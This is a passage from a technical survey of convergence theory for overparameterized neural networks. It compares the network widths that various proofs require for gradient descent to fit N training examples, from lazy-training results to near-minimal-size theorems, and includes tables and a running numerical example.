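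The main objection to lazy training is that networks in practice seem to succeed by changing their features, which the proofs rule out. Jacot and colleagues note that each unit's output changes less as the width grows, but the combined change remains significant, so the lower layers do contribute to the fit. However, these layers use features already present at the random start and do not develop new ones.

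Chizat and colleagues tested how much this matters by training widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, both in the usual way and with the output scaled up by 10⁷. At that scale, every ReLU they checked was active for the same inputs before and after training, a sign that the networks had become effectively linear in their weights.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
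|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, usual training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, usual training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

A linear method with random, untrained features reached 84.2% on the test images, well above both lazy networks. Training accuracy is more directly relevant to convergence proofs, and the lazy networks failed to fit about 40% of the training images despite having many more parameters than examples. Chizat and colleagues attribute low training accuracy at large scales to a poorly conditioned linear model, in which some errors shrink too slowly to disappear in a realistic number of steps. A positive λ_min(K) guarantees eventual convergence, but the guarantee has little practical value if λ_min(K) is tiny.

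The experiment does not show that every lazy network does badly, and Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed one that reached 77.4% on the test images. They also accept that standard networks become lazy if all their layers grow without limit, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

A network can fit its training data without lazy training. In another of their experiments, a network with 20 ReLUs was trained on 15 points in the plane labelled by a teacher with three units, and it reached nearly zero training loss from both small and large initial weights. Its units turned to match the teacher's three directions when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes a simple regression model that behaves similarly. A large initial scale leads to the fit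 with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, while a small scale leads to one that uses only a few features.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin also describe proofs for the case where features change. With the factor 1/m in front of the sum, each unit moves by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, so K changes during training and the stability argument fails. The proofs track the distribution of the hidden weights instead of the individual units. For some activations, they show that training can get stuck only if this distribution shrinks to isolated points, and then rule that out. But these proofs are for infinitely many units, so they do not give a width in terms of N.

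## How were the widths required by convergence proofs reduced?

Between 2018 and 2021, the width that convergence proofs required for networks with one hidden layer fell from order N⁶ to order N² and, under stronger assumptions, to order N. For deep ReLU networks, it fell from order N²⁴ in every hidden layer to order N³ in a single layer, ignoring factors that do not involve N. Some of these reductions came from tighter estimates within the same proof method, and others from a different initialisation, a different training procedure or more restrictive assumptions about the data.

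### Six powers of N for one hidden layer

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study the scaled network from the worked derivation above, but with ReLUs and random output signs. No two inputs are parallel, which guarantees that λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K in the limit of infinite width, is positive. The theorem needs a width of order

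N⁶/(λ⁴p³),

where p is the allowed probability of failure.

In this setting K changes only when a unit switches on or off for some input. If a unit's weights move by at most R, it can switch for an input only if its weighted sum started within R of zero. For standard Gaussian weights, this has probability at most about 0.8R, so each entry of K changes by order R on average. Du and colleagues add up the changes in all N² entries, which bounds the change in K by order N²R. For this bound to keep K well conditioned, R must be at most of order λ/N².

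During training, each unit's weights move a distance of at most √N‖r₀‖/(λ√m), where ‖r₀‖ is the initial error. Since ‖r₀‖ is of order √N, this distance is of order N/(λ√m). The proof requires it to be less than λ/N², which gives √m > N³/λ² and therefore m > N⁶/λ⁴. Of the three powers of N in the bound on √m, two come from adding up the entries of K and one comes from the movement of the weights.

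The first estimate is conservative because it treats all N² changes as if they reinforced each other. The width also grows as 1/p³, which is a million for a 1% chance of failure. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities to keep the proof short, and expected better ones to reduce the width. Their argument also covers training both layers with infinitely small steps, but this increases the required width by a logarithmic factor.

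The required width also depends on the size of the starting weights. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) restates the theorem with a starting scale κ, which adds a factor of 1/κ² to the width. Smaller starting weights put every unit closer to its switching point, so the same movement in the weights switches more units.

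### Deep ReLU networks

In a network with L layers, a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If each layer could double the change, the bound would grow like 2^L. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, avoid this exponential growth. They prove that random ReLU layers keep the length of a signal roughly constant, that two inputs a distance δ apart stay about that far apart in every layer, and that these properties still hold after any sufficiently small change in the weights. The proof has to cover every such change because the trained weights depend on the random initial weights, so it cannot treat them as newly drawn random numbers.

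The resulting width is a polynomial with very large exponents, which Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, give as N²⁴L¹²/δ⁸. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had not tried to reduce the exponents, and they attribute most of the exponents' size to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink.

Zou and Gu reduced the requirement to N⁸L¹²/δ⁴ for the same kind of network and data by improving two steps. The first is the lower bound on the gradient. To show that the contributions of different examples do not cancel, the earlier proof used units in the last hidden layer that start close to their switching point for one example. Zou and Gu used such units for all N examples. The groups of units for different examples do not overlap, so there are about N times as many useful units and the bound on the squared gradient is N times larger.

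The second improvement concerns the distance the weights travel. The earlier proof bounded the length of each step by the largest gradient possible at the current loss and added up the steps. Zou and Gu compare the length of each step with the fall in the square root of the loss that it produces. These falls cannot add up to more than the initial value, so the bound on the distance drops from order N³/(δ√m) to order N/√(δm). Their gradient bound holds within a distance of order δ^(3/2)/(N³L⁶) of the start. The weights stay inside that region if

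N/√(δm) < δ^(3/2)/(N³L⁶),

which rearranges to m > N⁸L¹²/δ⁴. For stochastic gradient descent with batches of B examples, the weights can travel much further, and the requirement rises to N¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴δ⁸).

Noy, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that even the improved bound would require about 10¹⁷² parameters to train a network of 1,001 layers on ImageNet. They reduce the width to order N²L by using a second random network, which is never trained, to determine which units are on for each example. Changes to the trained weights then cannot switch any unit on or off, so the proof no longer has to count switches. After training, the weights can be converted to those of an ordinary ReLU network of the same size that gives the same outputs on the training data.

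The theorem therefore shows that a gradient method can find a ReLU network of this width, but not that ordinary training of the ReLU network would find it. The theorem also requires a depth of at least order log N, although Noy and colleagues say the analysis extends to one hidden layer with a width of order N².

*Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (Gulcu, 2019) obtains a width of order N, independent of depth, for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. The theorem requires a smooth activation and assumes that the Jacobian has full rank, a property that the proofs above establish with considerable effort.

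### Using the spread of the inputs

For one hidden layer, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi replaced the sum over N² entries with a bound on the whole matrix, which produces the factor ‖X‖ in the earlier derivation. In the worst case ‖X‖² is N, so their condition for ReLUs, N‖X‖⁶/λ⁴, becomes N⁴/λ⁴. The exponent of N is two lower than in the condition of Du and colleagues.

The gain is larger for inputs drawn at random from the unit sphere, with N between d and a constant times d². For the softplus activation log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of the ReLU, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove that gradient descent fits the data if

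√(md) ≥ CN

for some constant C. The number of hidden weights, md, must therefore be at least of order N². For ReLUs the condition is √(md) ≥ CN²/d, or a width of order N⁴/d³. In the running example, these are 100,000 and 10 million units.

These theorems leave a failure probability of about 2/N however wide the network is.

### One wide layer

Nguyen's proof avoids counting switches by following the last hidden layer's outputs, as described earlier. Only that layer has to be wide, and gradient descent trains all the layers. The theorem compares α, the smallest singular value of the last hidden layer's feature matrix at the start, with the sizes of the weights. For one hidden layer, its three conditions are, up to constants,

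α² ≥ ‖X‖_F · w · ‖r₀‖
α³ ≥ ‖X‖_F² · v · ‖r₀‖
α² ≥ ‖X‖_F² · v².

Here ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared input entries, and w and v bound the largest singular values of the hidden and output weights, with a margin for the weights to move. The first condition keeps the weights within that margin, and the second keeps the feature matrix at rank N. The third ensures that the progress from updating the output weights at each step outweighs the disturbance from the hidden weights changing the features at the same time.

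The required width depends on the initial weights. Nguyen initialises the output weights to zero and multiplies random hidden weights by a large number β. Both α and w then grow in proportion to β, while v and ‖r₀‖ do not change. The left sides of the three conditions grow like β², β³ and β², while the right sides grow at most like β. If the data give the feature matrix rank N, a large enough β therefore satisfies all three, so a width of N is enough. The same method works at any depth.

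But with this initialisation, training the network is much like training the output layer alone. When the features are β times larger, the output weights need to be only about 1/β as large to fit the labels. The gradients of the hidden weights are proportional to the output weights, so the hidden layer hardly changes.

The second start is LeCun's initialisation, a standard choice that gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its unit. Nguyen assumes random inputs of length √d, so ‖X‖_F is √(Nd). For one hidden layer at least as wide as d, α² is then of order m, w is of order √(m/d), v is of order 1 and ‖r₀‖ is of order √N. Substituting these values turns the three conditions into

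m ≥ N², m ≥ Nd^(2/3) and m ≥ Nd.

As long as d is no larger than N, the first is the strictest, so the required width is of order N². (The paper asks for d ≥ N^r with r ≥ 2, apparently a slip, since the third condition would then need a width of at least N³.)

With more hidden layers, the third condition becomes harder to meet. A change in an early layer now reaches the wide layer through that layer's incoming weights, whose squared size can be of order m. The condition becomes

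α² ≥ Nd · m · v².

Since α² is also of order m, the width cancels, and making the layer wider does not help unless the output weights become smaller. They must satisfy v² ≤ 1/(Nd). Nguyen therefore starts them with variance m^(−4/3) instead of 1/m. They cannot stay arbitrarily small, though, because they have to move to fit the labels, and the first condition requires room for a movement of order Nd/√m. Squaring this and requiring it to be at most 1/(Nd) gives

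m ≥ N³d³.

If another hidden layer is wider than d, its width replaces d in this bound. The bound is close to N³ only if d and the other widths grow very slowly with N. In the running example, the factor d³ alone is a billion.

Nguyen also describes an earlier result, from 2020 with Marco Mondelli, for deep networks with a wide first hidden layer and later layers that narrow like a pyramid. In that result, the first layer's width can grow linearly or quadratically with N, but the activation has to be smooth.

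### Below N² with both layers trained

In *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) also train both layers of a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation. For well-spread inputs, their required width is N^(3/2)/d up to logarithms, so md is of order N^(3/2). This is a factor of √N below Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's requirement, and the failure probability shrinks as the network gets wider.

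This formula does not apply for every d. The proof bounds the Jacobian from below by the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, as Nguyen's does, so it requires at least N units. In the running example, that is ten times the 1,000 units the formula gives. The formula therefore gives the required width only when d is below about √N. For larger d, the proof requires a width of order N, which Song and colleagues describe as linear scaling.

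Two assumptions also limit how general the result is. The vector of labels must have Euclidean norm at most one, so with 10,000 examples a typical label is no larger than 0.01, whereas the other theorems for one hidden layer allow each label to be of order 1. The proof requires a small initial loss, and small labels help meet that requirement, partly replacing the width that other proofs need. The theorem also assumes that the output weights stay bounded throughout training, not only at the start. Song and colleagues suggest enforcing this bound by projecting the weights back after each step, but leave that to future work.

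### The bounds side by side

The last column of the table gives the width for 10,000 random inputs with 1,000 numbers each. It ignores constants and logarithms, sets λ, δ and L to 1, and assumes that the other layers in Nguyen's deep network are no wider than d.

| Result | Network | Width | Data | Start | Trained layers | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | N⁶/λ⁴ | No two inputs parallel | Gaussian, random output signs | Hidden | 10²⁴ |
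| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | N²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ | δ-separated | Gaussian | All but first and last | 10⁹⁶ |
| Zou and Gu | Deep, ReLU | N⁸L¹²/δ⁴ | δ-separated | Gaussian | All but last | 10³² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth | N²/d | Random, N up to order d² | Gaussian, balanced output signs | Hidden | 10⁵ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, ReLU | N⁴/d³ | Random, N up to order d² | Gaussian, balanced output signs | Hidden | 10⁷ |
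| Noy and colleagues | Deep, on/off patterns fixed | N²L | Bounded inner products | Gaussian | All but first and last | 10⁸ |
| Nguyen | Any depth, ReLU | N in one layer | Feature matrix of rank N | Zero output weights, enlarged hidden weights | All | 10⁴ |
| Nguyen | One hidden layer, ReLU | N² | Random, d up to N | LeCun | All | 10⁸ |
| Nguyen | Deep, ReLU | N³ × max(d, other widths)³ in one layer | Random | LeCun, smaller output weights | All | 10²¹ |
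| Song and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth | Larger of N and N^(3/2)/d | Well spread, very small labels | Gaussian, small combined scale | All | 10⁴ |

The exponents of N can't be compared directly when one theorem uses λ and another uses δ. For δ-separated inputs, λ is only guaranteed to be of order δ/N². Zou and Gu point out that substituting this value turns Du and colleagues' width of N⁶/λ⁴ into N¹⁴/δ⁴, which is larger than N⁸/δ⁴. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's ReLU theorem for δ-separated data also requires a large width, of order N⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴. In the running example this is 10³⁹, compared with 10⁷ in their theorem for random inputs.

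Which bound is smaller can also depend on the input dimension d. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's N⁴/d³ is smaller than Nguyen's N² only when d is above N^(2/3), which is about 464 for 10,000 examples. With the same number of examples and d = 200, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound would be about 1.25 billion units, compared with 100 million for Nguyen's.

The size of a deep network also depends on how many of its layers must be wide. Zou and Gu's proof requires every hidden layer to be wide, so two adjacent layers have 10⁶⁴ weights between them in the running example. Nguyen's proof requires only one wide layer, of 10²¹ units, which has 10²⁴ incoming weights if it receives input from a layer of 1,000 units.

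The proofs that give the smallest widths in the table, both 10⁴, rely on the output weights to fit the data. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require ten times as many units for smooth activations, but they show that training the hidden weights alone is enough.

### Results since 2021

Later work has lowered these widths further, so the table shows the history of the bounds, not the best ones known. Bombari and colleagues reduced the requirement for deep networks with random inputs to close to N parameters. For the worst case, *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (2022) analyses starting weights that are coupled instead of independent.

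Other theorems use a margin in place of λ. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) study two-class classification with the logistic loss, which falls towards zero as correct classifications become more confident. They assume that the network's linear approximation at the start of training can classify every example correctly with margin γ, using a weight change of length one. A width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸ is then enough, up to logarithmic factors, improving on an earlier L²²/γ⁸.

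This bound does not contain N explicitly, but γ can depend on N. For arbitrary labels, the kernel matrix guarantees only a margin of order √(λ/N), because matching N labels of size one can require a weight change of length √(N/λ). Substituting that margin gives a width of order L¹⁶N⁴/λ⁴. The bound is therefore much smaller than the others only when the labels follow a pattern that lets the network separate them easily at the start of training.

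## Has gradient descent been proved to work at the smallest possible size?

Gradient methods have been proved to fit N examples with close to N parameters, but the proofs restrict the data and usually require a special starting point. Fitting arbitrary real labels requires about N parameters, so the smallest possible network has about N/d units in one hidden layer, where d is the input dimension, or about √N units in each of two neighbouring hidden layers. Theorems from 2019 and 2020 come within logarithmic factors of N/d, and Bombari and colleagues come similarly close to √N for deep networks with standard smooth activations.

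### A quadratic network without bad minima

Ge, Wang and Zhao (2019), in *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently*, do without the tangent kernel. Their network has one hidden layer with the activation t², and its output weights aⱼ stay fixed at +1 for half the units and −1 for the other half. Its output is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ·x)² = xᵀMx, where M = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ.

M is a symmetric matrix with d(d+1)/2 independent entries, so fitting N labels means solving N linear equations in those entries. A solution exists for any labels if the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are linearly independent. Random inputs have this property with probability one when N ≤ d(d+1)/2.

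Training changes the weights wⱼ rather than M directly, so the loss is not convex. But with 2d + 2 units, every local minimum fits the data. To see why, let E = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where rᵢ is the training error on example i. If any error is non-zero, E is non-zero too, so uᵀEu is non-zero for some direction u. Suppose it is negative. The d + 1 units with output weight +1 have weight vectors in only d dimensions, so there are numbers cⱼ, whose squares sum to 1, with Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ = 0. If each of these wⱼ moves by s·cⱼu, the first-order changes in the output cancel, and the output increases by exactly s²(u·x)² on every input x. For small s, this lowers the loss because uᵀEu is negative. If uᵀEu is positive, the same argument works with the units whose output weight is −1.

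The loss may still have saddle points, so Ge and colleagues use perturbed gradient descent, which makes a small random change to the weights whenever progress stalls. They also add a small penalty to the loss to keep the weights bounded. They prove that this method brings the average squared error below any chosen ε in polynomial time, even if all the weights start at zero.

The network is close to the smallest possible size only when N is close to d²/2. For 10,000 examples with d = 141, it has 284 units and about 40,000 hidden weights, or four per example. With d = 1,000, as in the running example, it has 2,002 units and two million hidden weights, or 200 per example.

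A second theorem covers larger datasets by adding an untrained, random first layer with activation tᵖ for a fixed power p. The quadratic network receives 2√N random features from this layer instead of the d original coordinates. This works for N up to dᵖ and needs widths of order √N in both hidden layers. For 10,000 examples, the hidden layers have 200 and 402 units, with about 80,000 trained weights between them. The theorem allows any inputs, provided some Gaussian noise is added to each. Reducing the noise increases the bound on training time but not the required network size.

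Ge and colleagues also trained a quadratic network of 3,000 units on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The loss fell to about 0.1 and then decreased only slowly. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of the images, the loss fell below 0.00001. The network could also fit random labels on the noisy images, but could not fit them well on the originals. Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to very small singular values in the matrix of products xᵢxᵢᵀ for the original images. Linear independence of these products is therefore enough for the theorem, but training can be very slow when they are nearly dependent.

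### Random class labels

Classification is easier than fitting real numbers, because the output only needs the right sign. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proves that stochastic gradient descent can fit random labels of +1 and −1 on N random points on the unit sphere with about N/d hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that N = d^c for some constant c > 1. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The theorem covers ReLUs and most other common activations.

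The proof shows that gradient descent gets the correct sign on a fraction 1 − ε of the examples after about N/ε² steps. Proving that the width does not depend on ε took a separate argument. Getting every example right requires ε below 1/N, so Daniely's general theorem, which needs N/ε² parameters, would need about N³. The refined theorem needs only about N parameters, but gradient descent still takes on the order of N³ steps, or a trillion for 10,000 examples.

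The network starts from the mirrored initialisation used in the earlier proofs, with output weights ±B, where B is a large number that depends on the network and the length of training. Training is then lazy, meaning it is almost the same as training a linear model on fixed random features.

Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, removes the large output weights. The hidden weight vectors start perpendicular to one another with length one, and the output weights are ±1/√m. A single large gradient step then gives every example the right sign, with high probability, if the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are random and

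N ≤ dm/log⁴d.

This works because each example contributes its own term to the gradient, and after the step that term moves the example's output in the right direction by an amount of order log d. The initial output and the terms from all the other examples together contribute only about √(log d), so the output has the correct sign. Each hidden weight vector moves by at most about 1/log d of its length, which is small but far more than in the proofs that enlarge the output.

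The proof assumes that the activation's slope averages zero over Gaussian inputs, so that the other terms cancel. The absolute value meets this condition because its slope is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The ReLU does not, because its slope averages ½, and Daniely leaves that case open.

The theorem requires the width m to be at least log⁴d. But m cannot exceed d, because at most d vectors in d dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. For d = 1,000, log⁴d is about 2,280, so no width meets both conditions. Both can be met only when d is about 5,500 or more.

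### Real labels with about N/d units

For real labels, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, prove both an existence result and a bound for an iterative procedure. The existence result is the bound of 4⌈N/d⌉ ReLUs for inputs in general position mentioned earlier. It uses the difference

[σ((u + δv)·x − b) − σ(u·x − b)]/δ,

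which, for small enough δ, equals v·x on the training points on one side of the hyperplane u·x = b and zero on those on the other side. Subtracting a copy with a slightly larger b leaves v·x in a thin slab around the hyperplane and zero elsewhere. As with the earlier gates, the hyperplane passes through d of the inputs, but v can now be chosen to give them any d real labels. Four ReLUs therefore fit each group of d examples, and forty fit the running example.

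The procedure builds a network by adding two ReLUs at a time. It draws a random direction u and adds a difference of the same form with b = 0, taking v to be the sum of the inputs with u·x ≥ 0, each multiplied by its remaining error. This is the direction in which a gradient step on the squared loss would move a hidden unit with weights u. Each pair reduces the expected squared error by a constant factor. To bring it down to a fraction ε of its initial value, the procedure needs

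m ≥ 20ω(N/d) log(1/ε) · log(2N)/log(1/γ).

Here ω measures how evenly the inputs spread over the d dimensions, and γ bounds the cosine of the angle between any two inputs. For random inputs in the running example, ω is about 1.7 and γ about 0.18. The formula gives about 9,000 units for an error of 1%, whereas forty are enough for an exact fit. Both widths grow in proportion to N/d, apart from logarithmic factors, so the difference comes from those factors and the constant. The procedure also needs more units for each further reduction in error, whereas gradient descent on a fixed network would only need more steps. Bubeck and colleagues do not think adding units one at a time is an essential difference from Daniely's approach.

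The forty-unit network has very large weights. To measure a network's total weight, Bubeck and colleagues multiply the size of each unit's incoming weights by the size of its outgoing weight and add up the products. For random inputs and labels, any good fit has a total weight of at least order √N, which is roughly 100 in the running example. The network with four ReLUs per group has at least order N²/√d, or roughly three million, and the procedure's network has about N^(3/2), or roughly one million. Bubeck and colleagues also describe a second procedure that reaches nearly the smallest possible total weight with about N/(dε) units, ignoring a factor of log N raised to a power that depends on γ, which would be 72 in the running example.

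Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, prove convergence for an ordinary network of fixed size. Their inputs are random points on a sphere, with N between order d and a fixed power of d. They first find the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix K. In the limit of infinite width, the entry of K for two inputs is a sum of powers of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 on the diagonal but only about 1/√d for two different random inputs, so the higher powers add nearly the same positive amount to every diagonal entry and almost nothing elsewhere. This keeps all the eigenvalues away from zero.

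For ReLUs and N well below d², the smallest eigenvalue approaches ¼, while the diagonal entries are about ½. Montanari and Zhong prove that a finite network has nearly the same smallest eigenvalue once the number of hidden weights md exceeds N times a power of log(md). In simulations with d = 20 and ReLUs, K stopped being singular almost exactly when md passed N, which suggests that the logarithmic factor is an artefact of the proof.

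Convergence additionally requires a smooth activation, a mirrored start and a large enough output scale α. For labels without extreme values, gradient flow reaches zero loss exponentially fast if

md ≥ N(log md)^C and α ≥ C√(N²/(md)).

In the running example, with ten hidden weights per training example, α has to be about 32, ignoring the constant. At the usual scale, the second condition again requires md to be of order N². Montanari and Zhong think this requirement is probably an artefact of the proof.

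They also prove that these networks could not be much smaller. If the weights are at most a power of d, a network with one hidden layer needs md to be at least of order N/log d to fit random class labels on Gaussian inputs with a margin that is not extremely small. It needs this many weights even to get only a fixed fraction of the labels right, if that fraction is above half.

| Result | Method | Inputs | Labels | Units, without constants and logarithms | Outcome |
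|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Perturbed gradient descent, quadratic activation | Independent products, N up to d²/2 | Any real | d | Squared error below any ε |
| Daniely, 2019 | Stochastic gradient descent, large output weights | Random on a sphere | Random ±1 | N/d | Right sign on a fraction 1 − ε |
| Daniely, 2020 | One gradient step | Gaussian | Random ±1 | N/d, at most d | Right sign on every example |
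| Bubeck and colleagues | Adding pairs of ReLUs | Well spread | Any real | (N/d) log(1/ε) | Squared error reduced to a fraction ε |
| Montanari and Zhong | Gradient flow, large output scale | Random on a sphere | Real, without extreme values | N/d | Loss tends to zero |

### The tangent kernel of a deep network

Bombari and colleagues prove that widths of about √N, up to logarithms, are enough to keep a deep network's K well conditioned at a random start. Write m₁ and m₂ for the widths of the last two hidden layers. Their main condition is that m₁m₂ grows faster than N log⁸N. The theorem also makes these assumptions:

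- The activation is smooth, like the sigmoid, tanh or a smoothed ReLU.
- The inputs are independent random vectors of length about √d.
- Any function that changes no faster than its input stays close to its average over the data. Gaussian inputs satisfy this, as do random points on a sphere or cube and images from a generative network that turns Gaussian noise into pictures.
- Each layer is at most a constant factor wider than the one before it, starting from the d input coordinates.
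- The width of the last hidden layer is at least some small power of N.

Under these assumptions, with high probability over the inputs and the starting weights,

λ_min(K) ≥ c·m₁m₂

for some constant c > 0. Each example's gradient with respect to the weights between the last two hidden layers also has a squared length of order m₁m₂. If the N gradients were exactly perpendicular, the smallest eigenvalue from these weights would equal the smallest of those squared lengths. The bound therefore means that the gradients are, up to a constant, as independent as perpendicular vectors. When m₁ is of order d, the theorem also gives an upper bound of the same order. In a simulation with sigmoid units and two hidden layers of width d, the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to d², as predicted.

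### Centring the gradients

Like Nguyen's proof, this one keeps a single layer of weights, here the one between the last two hidden layers. Let fᵢ be the list of m₁ outputs that example i produces in the second-to-last hidden layer, and let bᵢ list how strongly each of the m₂ units in the last hidden layer affects the network's output. The derivatives for example i are all the products of an entry of fᵢ with an entry of bᵢ, so the matrix entry for examples i and k is

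(fᵢ·fₖ)(bᵢ·bₖ).

Known results bound the smallest singular value of a random matrix whose rows are independent and have mean zero. Once the weights are fixed, the rows here are independent because the inputs are, but their mean is not zero. Sigmoid outputs, for example, are always positive, so the lists fᵢ share a large common part, their mean μ. Subtracting μ is not automatically safe. If fᵢ = μ + gᵢ, then fᵢ·fₖ contains the cross terms μ·gᵢ and μ·gₖ, which can be negative, so the matrix without them could have a larger smallest eigenvalue than the original.

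Bombari and colleagues subtract the averages of fᵢ and bᵢ at the same time, so the large negative eigenvalues of some of the resulting terms cancel. They then subtract the average of the products, which may not be zero even though both factors now average zero. The total error from these steps is small compared with m₁m₂.

For the centred matrix, the bound on the smallest eigenvalue is the smallest squared row length, which is of order m₁m₂, minus a correction of order

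log²N · N^(1/4) · (m₁m₂)^(3/4).

The factor log²N comes from the possibility of unusually large values in a row. For the correction to be small compared with m₁m₂, log²N · N^(1/4) must be small compared with (m₁m₂)^(1/4). Raising both sides to the fourth power gives the condition that N log⁸N must be small compared with m₁m₂. The eighth power therefore comes from this estimate and need not reflect how the eigenvalue behaves.

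### From the eigenvalue to convergence

To keep K well conditioned during training, Bombari and colleagues duplicate the last hidden layer's units to create a mirrored initialisation, and multiply the variance of the output weights by γ = d³N² (this γ is unrelated to the cosine bound above).

The enlarged output weights play the same role as a large output scale. They shorten the distance the weights must travel by a factor of √γ, so the proof can control the change in J without extra width. With labels of typical size one and a small enough step size η, the theorem gives

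loss(θₜ) ≤ (1 − cηγm₁m₂)ᵗ loss(θ₀).

The largest permitted η is of order 1/(γNdm₂), so γ cancels and the loss falls by a fraction of order m₁/(Nd) per step. When m₁ is of order d, reducing the loss by a constant factor takes about N steps.

This training is so lazy that the weights barely move. In the running example, γ is 10¹⁷, so a typical output weight starts at about 300 million. With 1,000 units in each of the last two hidden layers before duplication, and ignoring logarithms, the weights travel a total distance of about 10⁻⁹. Spread evenly over the two million weights between those layers, this movement changes each one by about 10⁻¹² from a typical starting size of 0.03. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 0.03 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would erase the change.

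Bombari and colleagues also trained networks with four layers of weights on Gaussian inputs and labels, with all three hidden layers as wide as the input. The final loss, averaged over ten trials, dropped from about 1 to 0 when the width reached order √N. But these networks used ReLUs, standard starting weights and Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, so the experiment doesn't test the convergence theorem in its own setting. Training still succeeded at a similar size without the theorem's duplicated units and enormous output weights, which suggests that they are needed only for the proof.

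Their convergence theorem is, to their knowledge, the first for deep networks with the minimum number of parameters. Ge and colleagues had already proved convergence for networks with two hidden layers of width of order √N, but they used polynomial activations and trained only one layer. The later theorem covers standard smooth activations and networks of any fixed depth, with all layers trained.

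### How far does this close the gap?

The two results for widths near √N still make very different assumptions.

| | A fit exists (Yun and colleagues) | Gradient descent finds a fit (Bombari and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every set of distinct inputs | Random, with high probability |
| Activation | ReLU | Smooth |
| Equal widths | 2√N | Growing faster than √N·log⁴N |
| Examples | No limit in terms of d | Fewer than order d²/log⁸N |
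| Starting weights | None needed | Duplicated units, enlarged output weights |

The limit on the number of examples follows from the limit on how fast layers can widen. If each layer can be only a constant factor wider than the last, then at a fixed depth every width is at most of order d, and m₁m₂ is at most of order d². The existence theorem gives a network with two hidden layers of 200 units for 10,000 points in the plane. The convergence theorem does not apply to points in the plane as N grows, because the widths would have to stay bounded. Bombari and colleagues point out that standard image datasets have fewer than d² examples, which is true if we ignore the logarithms. For example, MNIST has 60,000 images, and its d² is about 615,000.

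When the logarithms are included, the theorem does not give a useful width at any of these sizes. For N = 10,000, √N·log⁴N is about 720,000, which is 72 times N. This width falls below N only when there are more than about 200 billion examples. The result therefore improves the growth rate from N to nearly √N, but does not guarantee that a smaller network will work for a dataset of ordinary size. The true threshold may be much lower, as it was in Montanari and Zhong's simulations for one hidden layer.

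Bombari and colleagues believe that the smooth activation and the limit on widening layers are purely technical assumptions, and they leave removing them as an open question. The restriction on the data is different, because some datasets really are harder. If two inputs are almost identical, so are their gradients, and λ_min(K) is therefore close to zero at any width. A ReLU network with 2√N units per layer can still fit opposite labels on those two inputs, but only with large weights, and a proof that relies on K would guarantee only very slow progress.

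## How much do the data change the width that is needed?

Depending on the data, gradient descent may need only about log N units to fit N examples, or it may fail at every width. A few dozen ReLUs can fit 10,000 arbitrary labels if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. But with small initial weights and many noisy examples of a linear rule, a ReLU network of any width can settle near the least-squares fit and never fit the labels exactly. For classification, the width in the proofs depends mainly on how well the randomly initialised network can separate the classes.

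### Nearly perpendicular inputs

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, study the network

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x)

with ReLUs and the squared loss. Gradient flow trains both layers. Each output weight must start at least as large as its unit's incoming weight vector, so |aⱼ| ≥ ‖wⱼ‖. The inputs must also barely overlap. To measure the overlap, take the N-by-N matrix of inner products between inputs, set its diagonal to zero and compute its largest singular value. For inputs of length one and labels of equal size, this overlap must be below 1/√N. The loss then tends to zero with probability at least 1 − ε if

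m ≥ 4 log(N/ε).

For 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 0.01, this is 56 units.

The proof shows that every example always has at least one active unit, meaning a unit whose weighted sum is positive on that example. As long as this holds, the loss falls at a relative rate of at least

(2/N) × (1 − overlap) × minᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ²,

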